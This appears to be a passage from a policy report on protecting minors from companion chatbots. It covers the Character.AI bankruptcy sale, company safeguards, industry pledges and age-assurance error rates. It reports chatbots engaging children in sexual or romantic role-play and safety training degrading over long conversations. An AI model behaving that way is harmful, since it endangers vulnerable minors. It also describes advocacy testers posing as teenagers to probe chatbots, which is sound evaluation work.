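The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder on 24 November, on condition that Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer. The company had asked to keep this confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. Harrison Dupré reports that the company then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The disclosure was useful because regulators can't easily hold an owner to account without knowing who it is.

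Character.AI held the auction on 1 December and announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) also reports the cash figure. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, will get the platform if the deal falls through.

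Disney won a separate, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million. According to Faisal, it covers code for training and safety but no user data or finished models. Disney will not own the app, so the licence gives it no control over who may chat there.

### Who could enforce the promises

When it announced the result, the company said that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would transfer to Smirks and Pangs, and that the buyer was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. It rejected the description of the deal as a sale of data to a data buyer, saying that users' information was moving with the app so that they could keep their characters and chats. That is a reasonable point about adults, many of whom would be upset to lose years of conversations.

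Excluding minors' accounts from the sale is a real improvement. A week earlier, the states had been fighting a sale that included 2.1 million of these accounts, and their pressure very probably helped change the terms. How much each promise is worth depends on where it is written down.

| Promise | Where it stands | Who could enforce it after closing |
|---|---|---|
| No under-18 accounts or data will transfer | A term of the deal, according to the company | The two companies, if it is in their contract; the court too, if it is in the sale order |
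| The buyer will maintain safety and privacy standards | The company's announcement | Nobody directly; consumer-protection authorities might act if the buyer misled its own users |
| The seller's statements on consent, age checks and minors are true | The contract of 16 November | Nobody under the contract, because the statements expire at closing |
| Minors will have no open-ended chat | Character.AI's own policy | Nobody, unless the sale order or a law requires it |

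The exclusion would be weak if only the two companies could enforce it. After closing, the seller will be little more than a legal shell with creditors to pay, and the buyer is unlikely to object to receiving data that should have been excluded. If the exclusion is in the court's order, the states could ask the judge to enforce it.

The promise about standards is weaker still, because the seller made it on the buyer's behalf and did not define the standards. Smirks and Pangs could keep a crisis pop-up, drop the chat ban and say it was still maintaining high standards. SB 243 applies to whoever operates the chatbot, regardless of what a buyer agreed to take on.

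The ban will not necessarily disappear when the sale closes. The software already enforces it, so the new owner would have to choose to remove it. If it did, 42 attorneys general would probably notice, and the removal would look bad in any later lawsuit. The new owner would therefore have reasons to keep the ban for a while, though nothing in the announced deal requires it to.

### Minors recorded as adults

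The promise to exclude under-18 accounts works only if the company can identify them. The states say that Character.AI had no adequate age verification from 2022 to 2025, and that it probably recorded a significant amount of children's data as adult data. If the company selects accounts by declared birth date, the buyer will receive the chats of any child who gave an adult's date. The age checks introduced with the ban may have caught some of these children, but are less likely to have caught those who stopped using the app before then.

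Some users also turn 18 after writing their chats. Suppose a girl opened an account in 2023, at 16, and gave her real birth date. By December 2026 she is an adult, and the company's promise about "accounts of under-18 users" may no longer cover her, even though she wrote most of her chats as a child. In their November objection, the states asked for protection for chats that users "created when they were minors", which would cover her. The company's announcement does not make clear whether its promise would too.

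The sale also includes Character.AI's models, which the company has disclosed it trains on users' interactions. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that excluding children's chats from the sale would not remove what the models had already learned from them. Models can sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data, and even if these did not, the buyer would still benefit commercially from the children's chats.

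The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data. They cited Federal Trade Commission cases, including a 2022 order that made WW International and its children's app, Kurbo, destroy models built with young children's data. That remedy would be much more drastic here, since the models are a large part of what Smirks and Pangs is paying for. Also, no one has proven how much of the training data came from minors. Jones notes that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it kept records of where each model's training data came from, so an examiner with access to those records might be able to find out.

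### What the court could still require

The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. As of 6 December it had not ruled, so there was no sale order or conditions to examine. The company expects to close the deals around 31 December. Since Smirks and Pangs was already an approved opening bidder, new objections after the auction may be mostly limited to how the auction was run and any changes to the bidder's contract. The judge already has the states' November objections.

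The 2025 sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, shows how states can turn a seller's assurances into obligations. Several states agreed not to oppose the sale in return for safeguards that included a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data, according to ABI. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri wrote in its opinion that other states, including California and Texas, still opposed the sale, but it approved the sale anyway.

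The states in Character.AI's case could seek a similar bargain, but they want broader terms. Bankruptcy courts already handle privacy terms similar to a right to delete data, whereas a rule against open-ended chat with minors would govern how the buyer runs its product for years. Smirks and Pangs could agree to such a rule, and the judge could include it in the order. Otherwise, the sale itself would leave the new owner free to end the ban.

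## Voluntary measures at other companies and joint industry codes

Character.AI has banned teenagers from open-ended chat, but OpenAI, Meta and Google still allow it. They rely on rules about what a chatbot may say to a minor and on tools for parents. Most of these safeguards are voluntary too, so each company can withdraw its own. Companies could make their promises harder to break by binding one another through industry self-regulation, but similar policies are not enough. Self-regulation requires a shared code, a body that checks whether members follow it, and sanctions for those that do not.

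### What the companies do for minors

By late 2026 OpenAI and Meta had built broadly similar protections. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) sets out most of the current rules for ChatGPT, while Meta has announced its rules piece by piece.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Meta (Meta AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13 | 13 |
| Teen defaults | More caution on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content; break reminders | Answers meant to suit ages 13 and over; access to AI characters paused in early 2026 |
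| Parents can control | Quiet hours, study hours, voice, images, memory, use of chats for training | A stricter content setting; time limits on Instagram |
| Parents can see | No conversations | Recent topics, but no messages |
| Alerts to parents | Signs of acute distress; some concerns about eating disorders | Possible suicide or self-harm risk |
| Romantic role-play | Barred for under-18s, along with romantic language | Barred for under-18s |
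| Published policy | Detailed rules for under-18s | Summaries in company announcements |

The parental tools at both companies help only families that set them up, because a parent gets no alerts without linking an account or turning on supervision. The defaults apply without any action by a parent, but only if the company has recognised the user as a minor. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that changes to OpenAI's parental controls may not take effect immediately and that some apply only to new conversations. A parent who tightens a setting because of a worrying chat may therefore not affect that chat.

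Meta gives parents slightly more information. According to its help page, parents can see up to ten topics from the past seven days, and the teenager can see the same list. A topic such as "health" could cover a biology assignment or something much more serious, so the list mainly gives parents a reason to start a conversation with their teenager.

In 2025, Google began opening its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, the company's parental-control service, and let those parents switch Gemini off. This involves a parent from the start, whereas a 15-year-old can in practice use ChatGPT without a parent ever linking an account.

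xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, accepted users from 13 with a parent's permission under its terms of service. In July 2025 it nevertheless introduced sexually explicit chatbots, according to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The following month 44 state attorneys general warned xAI, Meta and OpenAI to restrict sexually explicit material. xAI does not appear to have published anything as detailed as OpenAI's rules for teenagers.

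Replika, a companion app from the small company Luka, is for adults only, so its main safeguard for children is the age limit. Such a limit costs a company very little if nobody checks ages. Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had lacked a working age check.

### OpenAI after the Raine suit

In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. On 26 August, after *The New York Times* had reported the suit, OpenAI published a post on how it handles mental health crises (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*).

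OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) did not name the Raines, but it was unusually frank about how ChatGPT's safeguards could fail. OpenAI said the safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could "degrade" as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, then give an answer that violated the safeguards many messages later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block a reply.

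The first weakness matters a great deal in a product that people confide in. Someone in distress is probably more likely to keep talking for hours than someone asking for a recipe, so the safeguards may be least reliable in the conversations they exist for.

The post promised parental controls, which OpenAI introduced that autumn. A parent could link to the account of a child aged 13 or over, turn off memory or chat history, block use at certain hours and receive an alert if the child seemed distressed, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*.

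In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Under these principles, ChatGPT should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and take extra care with romantic role-play, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

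OpenAI describes these principles as intended behaviour, so they are not evidence of what ChatGPT does. Publishing them is still useful, because a researcher who finds ChatGPT flirting with a 15-year-old can point to a rule OpenAI wrote, and the company can't easily claim it never meant to prevent this.

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages, which extended the teen defaults to some minors who had not identified themselves as minors (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). ChatGPT for Teens followed in August, with homework tools and tighter rules on emotional attachment. OpenAI does not want the chatbot to speak romantically to teenagers, make them emotionally reliant on it or suggest that it has feelings of its own. Ten days after that launch, OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor in support of the bill that became Adam's Law, including its requirement for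 independent audits.

OpenAI has also reported progress on long conversations, but its figures are hard to compare. In 2025, it said its updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*.

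A model that already responded safely 95% of the time could not do so 50% more often, so the second test must have been harder or measured something different. OpenAI said it had designed that test around challenging cases but did not give the starting rate. If the 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses might have risen from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, which would be very different levels of safety for a teenager in a crisis.

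The May update also dealt with warning signs spread across separate chats. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat, a specially trained model can write a short factual note about it. ChatGPT may use the note for a limited time if a later chat raises a serious concern, even if the user's question there seems ordinary. In OpenAI's own tests, this improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%, but the company again gave no starting rate. It still called recognising gradual risk "a difficult, long-term challenge".

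### Meta's internal guidelines and what followed

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for staff and contractors building and training the company's products. The document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

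Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also admitted the company had enforced its policy inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document. In his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Edward Markey objected that the company had changed the rules only after the press obtained them.

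If Stone was right about the policy, Meta's staff had been working from guidelines that contradicted it, and a parent who had read all of Meta's public statements would not have known. This is a strong reason to distrust a safeguard whose rules nobody outside the company can read, even if the company's public position is sensible.

*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta first promised to train its chatbots to avoid flirtatious conversations with minors and to refer minors to experts instead of discussing self-harm directly. In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to block individual AI characters or turn off one-on-one chats with them altogether. These characters are personas like those on Character.AI, separate from Meta's general assistant.

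In January 2026, before introducing those controls, Meta went further and announced a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a new version. The pause applied to users who said they were teenagers and to those Meta suspected were. It resembled Character.AI's ban, but Meta called it temporary and left its assistant open to teenagers.

Parental supervision therefore came to focus mainly on the assistant. Meta introduced the list of topics in April with *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). In July it began alerting supervising parents on Instagram if a chat suggested that their child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* explains that an AI system flags the chat and a person reviews it before Meta sends the alert. If the child's meaning is unclear,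 Meta alerts the parent.

That policy will probably miss fewer children in danger but raise more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting in many families, but some teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know that a stranger might read the chat and tell a parent. How much good the alerts do will depend partly on whether those teenagers turn to a person or to another chatbot instead.

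Meta was slower to add supervision to its other products. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents could not see topics from the separate Meta AI app until October 2026. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that alerts came to Facebook later that month.

Meta's rule on romance is no longer voluntary in New Mexico. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) orders Meta to prevent under-18s in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta had already said it trained its assistant to avoid these interactions, but the order requires it to prevent them. DW reports that Meta has promised to appeal, so the order could still be overturned. The judge refused to appoint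 a child safety monitor because he found the state's plans for one too vague. State officials will have to check compliance themselves or find someone else to do it, and can return to court if Meta falls short.

### Pledges that companies have made together

OpenAI and Meta have each set up a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI. The non-profit ConnectSafely reviewed OpenAI's guides for parents, and its chief executive publicly supported Meta's alerts. Good advice can improve a product, but neither company has to follow it. A promise by one company also does not bind the other, so these measures remain separate company policies.

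The joint pledge that deals most directly with children is Safety by Design, which the child-safety group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human drew up in 2024. According to PetaPixel's *Leading AI Companies Promise to Protect Children From Dangers of AI* (2024), its ten signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, but not xAI or Character.AI. The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024) describes the pledge's purpose as combating the creation and spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A company could fully meet that aim and still offer a chatbot that a lonely 13-year-old finds hard to stop using.

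In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader White House agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

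This agreement comes closer to self-regulation because it provides for checks. Companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, then internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. But LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. None of the four commitments is specifically about children, although companies could ask the same evaluators to test how their chatbots treat minors.

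LaCasse also describes the Dumfries House Principles, which several developers signed in Britain after a meeting with King Charles III. The ten principles call for AI that is safe, honest and under human control, but it is unclear whether they are binding.

As of early December 2026, no joint code on children and companion chatbots appears to combine common rules, outside checks and a sanction. Two older American schemes for protecting children had all three.

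| Scheme | Shared code | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety by Design | Principles on AI-generated abuse material | Mainly the companies | None announced |
| Joint Commitment | General AI safety commitments | Outside evaluators and compliance committees, still to come | Unknown |
| Dumfries House Principles | Ten broad principles | No checking body announced | None announced |
| Video-game ratings | Rating and advertising rules | An industry rating board | Fines, a changed rating, refusal by shops |
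| Privacy safe harbors | Rules at least as protective as the federal ones | Industry bodies approved by the FTC | Discipline by the body; FTC action |

### Video-game ratings

The American games industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games raised the prospect of legislation. Publishers disclose a game's content to the board, which assigns an age rating and can fine a publisher that hides something relevant. Publishers comply in large part because console makers and large retailers generally refuse unrated games, so a publisher that ignores the board loses most of its customers.

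The FTC tested whether shops enforced video game age ratings by sending in children aged 13 to 16 without an adult. In 2000, 85% of them could buy a game rated for players aged 17 and over, but by 2013 only 13% could. This is good evidence that an industry can change its behaviour without a law requiring it, though the change took more than a decade, and a federal agency was publishing the test results during that time. The tests did not measure whether the ratings were accurate or what children played at home.

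In 2005, the board also changed the rating of a major game, *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, to adults only after players found a hidden sexual scene in it, and large retailers stopped selling that version.

Chatbots have no equivalent of those retailers. App stores could refuse an operator that fails a safety check, but people can also reach most chatbots through a web browser. Parents would also learn less from a single rating, because a chatbot produces new material in every conversation and its operator can replace the model at any time. The games board faces a similar problem with online play, and warns buyers that it does not rate players' interactions with one another. A rating scheme for chatbots would need repeated testing after release.

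Meta has no ratings body, but in October 2025 it said that film ratings for ages 13 and over had inspired its AI's responses to teenagers. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the trade body behind American film ratings, Meta added a notice that the association was not rating Instagram's content or endorsing Meta's settings.

### Safe harbors under the children's privacy law

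The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts how online services collect data from children under 13, which is a major reason so many services set their minimum age at 13. The law also lets industry bodies run "safe harbor" programmes, which are co-regulation in the sense used earlier. The FTC approves a programme if its rules protect children at least as well as the federal ones, and if it assesses its members every year and disciplines those that don't comply. A company that follows an approved programme's rules counts as complying with the federal rule.

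The programmes have sometimes checked their members poorly. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which ran one of the programmes alongside other privacy certification schemes, had failed to carry out promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2021 another operator, Aristotle, left the list of approved programmes after FTC staff raised concerns that it was not monitoring its members adequately.

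A programme earns fees from the companies it certifies, and may lose them to a more lenient competitor if its checks are strict. A body that certified chatbots would have much the same incentive to be lenient. The FTC can counter that incentive by withdrawing a programme's approval, and in 2025 it strengthened its supervision by requiring programmes to publish their membership lists and report more to the agency. No public authority has comparable power over whoever ends up checking the chatbot companies' pledges.

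## Age assurance: finding out who is a child

A rule for minors protects a child only if the company treats that child as a minor. ChatGPT's teen defaults, Meta's pause on AI characters and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat all depend on how the company classifies a user's age.

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age group, from a declared birth date to an identity document. Every method makes two kinds of error. It can treat a child as an adult, so the child gets no protection, or treat an adult as a child, so the adult loses features or has to prove their age. Engineers disagree about which error to call a false positive and which a false negative, because some systems are designed to detect adults and others to detect children. With any given system, a company can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

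### How companies estimate or check age

Asking for a birth date costs almost nothing and reveals little about the user. But self-declared ages are easy to falsify, as *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a 2026 paper from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, notes. Few adults pretend to be 14, however, so a company can generally believe a user who claims to be a child.

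Companies can also infer age from what a person does on the service. When Character.AI announced its ban, it was judging users' ages by the type of character they chatted with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. ChatGPT's system may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use it and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The prediction can change, so an account may move to the teen version after months in the adult one.

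Some signs of a user's age are much more reliable than others. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, ran a trial for the Australian government. Its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* lists school year and electoral enrolment among the possible signals. Being on the electoral roll is close to proof of adulthood in most countries. A preference for high-school romance characters is only weak evidence that a user is a child, because many adults share it.

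Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age from a selfie, using features such as skin texture and bone structure. It is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, and it does not need to identify the person. Because the estimate is often wrong by two or three years, a company can set a threshold above the age limit, called the challenge age. With a limit of 18, for example, it might accept only people whose estimated age is at least 25 and ask everyone else for other evidence.

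An identity document is the most accurate of these methods but also the most revealing, so companies tend to ask for one only when needed. Character.AI first examines account data and does nothing further if it concludes that the user is an adult. Users who dispute being classed as minors can take a selfie, and the verification company Persona asks for an identity document only if the selfie check fails, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). OpenAI also uses Persona, which may ask for a selfie, a document or both, depending on the country. Anthropic, which restricts its chatbot Claude to adults, disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and reinstates them if the user passes a check by another company, Yoti (Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*).

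From 1 January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) will require operating systems to ask for age information when someone sets up an account. App developers must request the user's age bracket through a signal from the device. There are four brackets: 12 and under, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 and over. According to the law firm Goodwin, developers must accept the bracket they receive unless they have "clear and convincing evidence" that it is wrong. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

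This system still relies on declared ages, so the law does not solve the problem of false birth dates. It does let a parent enter a child's age once, when setting up a phone, instead of relying on the child to give it to each app. SB 243's break reminders apply to users whom an operator knows to be minors, and an operator that has received the age bracket "13 to 15" would find it hard to deny knowing. However, the duty to request a bracket falls on app developers, so it may do less for children who use a chatbot in a web browser. Those children may have to rely on the separate duty to determine age under Adam's Law.

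### Error rates in independent trials

The Australian government's 2025 trial shows how poorly facial age estimation separates children close to an age limit. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) gives results from seven providers at a limit of 13. On average, their systems accepted 63% of 12-year-olds and 45% of 10-year-olds as at least 13, although the sample of 10-year-olds was only 183. They also rejected 24% of 13-year-olds.

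With the age limit set at 16, six providers' systems accepted 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 25% of children under 13. They rejected 14% of 16-year-olds and 9% of 17-year-olds, according to the trial's table, though its text gives lower figures for both ages. These averages leave out two providers with consistently poor results, so the overall results were somewhat worse.

The Age Check Certification Scheme nevertheless concluded that companies can use age estimation effectively, provided they don't expect it to enforce an exact age limit. It described a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of the limit, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, and recommended buffers to deal with it. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, reanalysed the data and found no commercially viable system. It objected that one recommended system would treat over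 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16.

The certifiers have the better argument about adults-only services, but their argument is weaker for services with a minimum age of 13. Services that use a buffer send people near the age limit to another check. Most 19-year-olds can show a driving licence or similar document, but 13-year-olds often have none. Facial estimation is therefore much more useful for keeping teenagers out of adult products than for keeping 12-year-olds out of products for teenagers.

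The best evidence on the age limit of 18 comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory that tests developers' software on large collections of official photographs. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested the software at different challenge ages. The table gives results from their August 2025 update for one of the most accurate programs, from Regula, and for Yoti's newest submission at the time. The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17, with the younger ages weighted less, and the figures for adults cover ages 18 to 71.

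| Challenge age | Regula: minors accepted as adults | Regula: adults asked for more proof | Yoti: minors accepted as adults | Yoti: adults asked for more proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 0.1% | 21.6% |

These results are far better than the Australian ones, mainly because of the buffer. The buffer also causes most of the inconvenience to adults, rather than software errors. A perfect program with a challenge age of 25 would still stop everyone aged 18 to 24, who make up 13% of the adults in this calculation. That share would be much larger on Character.AI, whose core audience is young.

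The averages also hide large differences between children. At a challenge age of 25, Yoti's program accepted 1% of 14-year-olds as adults but nearly 7% of 17-year-olds. Among 17-year-olds born in East Africa, it accepted about 11% of girls and 1% of boys. Hanaoka and colleagues found that most programs made this error more often with girls than with boys, so a company that checks only its overall error rate could leave some groups of girls much less protected.

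The photographs were also easier to assess than selfies. Immigration office staff took them against a plain background, after people had removed their glasses (NIST, 2026). Error rates rose when image quality was lower, as it is likely to be in a selfie taken by a teenager in a dim bedroom.

The software is still improving. In NIST's May 2026 results, differences between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest programs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Dermalog's software had the lowest rate of accepting minors at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%. That is higher than Regula's 0.3% in the table, but the two figures must measure different groups or weight ages differently, so they do not show that the technology got worse.

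Vendors' own figures need to be read with the same care. Yoti says its software correctly places 99.3% of 13-to-17-year-olds under 21, as Biometric Update reported. ITIF repeats the figure without mentioning the age of 21, so a reader could easily take it as the share of teenagers the software places under 18. Some of those teenagers may have received estimates of 18, 19 or 20, and a company that set its cutoff at 18, with no buffer, would let them in.

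### An illustrative platform with 20 million users

Even a low error rate can affect many people on a large platform. SiliconANGLE (2025) put minors at about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users. The following example uses those two figures with invented error rates, so it does not describe Character.AI's system.

Suppose the system catches 90% of the 2 million minors and wrongly flags 5% of the 18 million adults. It misses 200,000 minors. It flags 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults. The company could flag users on weaker evidence until the system catches 98% of minors and wrongly flags 15% of adults.

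| | Original threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught | 1,800,000 | 1,960,000 |
| Minors missed | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 900,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Adults as a share of those flagged | 33% | 58% |

The tighter threshold protects 160,000 more children and flags 1.8 million more adults, or about 11 adults for each extra child. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged adults. They can keep using the teen version of ChatGPT without proving their age, whereas on Claude they lose their account until they pass a check. OpenAI can justify a stricter threshold than Anthropic could, because adults it flags by mistake lose less.

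The result also depends on how many users are actually minors. If minors made up 20% of users, which is possible where the estimate relies on declared birth dates, the original system would miss 400,000 of them.

A second check helps adults more than it helps the children the system has missed. On a platform that works like Character.AI, a child whose account looks like an adult's never has to take a selfie, so better face-scanning software doesn't affect that child. The selfie matters for children the first step has caught. Suppose a tenth of the 1.8 million flagged minors dispute the decision. If the company uses a generous buffer and the software accepts 2% of them as adults, 3,600 get through. With no buffer, the software might accept 40%, or 72,000. In both cases, the 200,000 minors the system missed at the start are the larger problem.

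### Privacy and anonymity

The main objection to age checks is that a company has to check adults to identify children. The think tank ITIF argues that requiring checks of every user would make adults reveal their identities to use lawful services, and would exclude those who have no government ID or refuse to give up their anonymity. It sees this as a problem for free speech as well as privacy. The objection is particularly strong for chatbots, because people tell them things they would not want attached to their names.

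Checking only the users a system flags reduces this problem but does not remove it. When OpenAI introduced age prediction, some adults found themselves in teen mode and complained that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Inference also intrudes on privacy, since the company has to analyse people's behaviour to decide whom to flag. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it, so an adult who dislikes both methods must choose between continued analysis and giving Persona a selfie or a document.

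Defenders of age checks point to several technical ways to protect privacy. Software can estimate age on the user's phone, so the photograph never leaves it. Two providers in the Australian trial worked this way. If the photograph does leave the phone, the checker can delete it soon afterwards. OpenAI says Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. A third party can also check someone's age and send the platform a token, a digital message confirming only that the user is over 18. The checker need not learn what the person says to the chatbot.

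These designs address much of the objection when companies use them. OpenAI's arrangement is not a pure token system, because the company may receive the user's date of birth. Deletion also depends on trust, because an outsider cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a photograph. Biometric Update reported that some providers in the Australian trial were building tools that would let the police or regulators retrace a person's age check. Such tools work only if the provider keeps records. On-device estimation therefore offers better protection than a promise to delete.

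ITIF would prefer a "child flag", an optional setting through which a parent marks a device account as a child's. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on. Adults would disclose nothing, whereas under AB 1043 every account holder is asked for their age. But the flag would protect only children whose parents turn it on, and those parents are probably the ones most likely to use parental controls anyway.

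### Giving every user the child-safe version

A company could avoid checking ages by giving everyone the version it considers safe for children. No child would then miss out on protection because the company mistook them for an adult. Vulnerable adults would benefit too. Meetali Jain, one of the lawyers for the families suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Law that some adults are also susceptible to the manipulation built into these products.

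Giving everyone the version meant for minors would affect adults much more on some products than on others. ChatGPT's teen version can still answer questions and help with work, so most adults might lose little. Character.AI's version for minors has no open-ended chat, so giving it to everyone would remove the main product. Adults would also lose romantic and violent fiction that they are entitled to read and write. OpenAI says it wants age prediction to let it "treat adults like adults".

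The case for a universal rule is therefore strongest where adults have little reason to want the alternative. A chatbot should respond safely to a suicidal user of any age, and a company that does this for everyone does not have to guess correctly that the user is 16. For sexual role-play, a company could make the safe version the default and ask for proof of age only from people who want the adult features. Far fewer children would reach those features than if the company inferred users' ages, but every adult who wanted them would have to go through a check.

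### What the companies disclose

OpenAI describes the signals it uses, how to correct a mistake and how long Persona keeps a selfie. It admits that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. The only error rate comes from a *Wall Street Journal* story, summarised by The Decoder in March 2026, which reported that the system classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases and that the service had about 100 million under-18 users a week. Those figures imply that up to 12 million children lack teen protections, but the true number is probably lower because users who give an age under 18 at sign-up get the protections automatically.

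How much that error matters also depends on what the adult version contains. A 12% error rate would have mattered much more with the "Adult Mode" that OpenAI was then planning, which was to include erotic content. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

Character.AI has explained the order of its checks but does not appear to have published how many minors its system misses or how many adults it flags. Anthropic's help page on age checks doesn't give error rates either. None of the three companies appears to disclose the threshold at which it flags an account, or whether its errors affect girls more than boys. Independent trials cannot fill these gaps, because NIST and the Australian government tested facial estimation, whereas Character.AI and OpenAI begin by inferring age from their own users' data, which outsiders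 do not have. Persona, which both companies use to check selfies, took part in the Australian trial but does not appear under its own name in NIST's August 2025 results.

The companies may not know their own error rates precisely either. To measure them, a company needs a representative group of users whose real ages it has established in another way. Users who verify their ages are not representative, because most of them are probably adults trying to leave the teen version, and children whom the system has mistaken for adults have no reason to verify.

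## What outside tests have found

Even when a company recognises a user as a child, its chatbot may respond badly. Advocacy groups, journalists and academics check for this by posing as teenagers, typing what a teenager in trouble might type, and scoring the replies. They don't need the company's permission, but they see only what an ordinary user would see. The most useful tests repeat an earlier one after a company has changed its product, because comparing the results gives some idea of whether the change worked.

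### Character.AI before the ban

In April 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* rated Character.AI an "Unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. Testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and adults to try to elicit sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation, hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. Character.AI refused many prompts from the teenage accounts, which suggests its 2024 safeguards had some effect. Testers still obtained sexual role-play on those accounts, and some found the safeguards seemed to disappear in voice conversations. The rating is a judgement based on examples like these rather than a measured failure rate.

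Two other advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, counted harmful replies. In ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15. They registered every account to a minor and told each character the child's age within five minutes. Each persona spent 15 minutes with each of ten popular characters. The researchers then held 30- to 60-minute conversations with the 26 characters that had offered ideas of their own and shown curiosity about the user.

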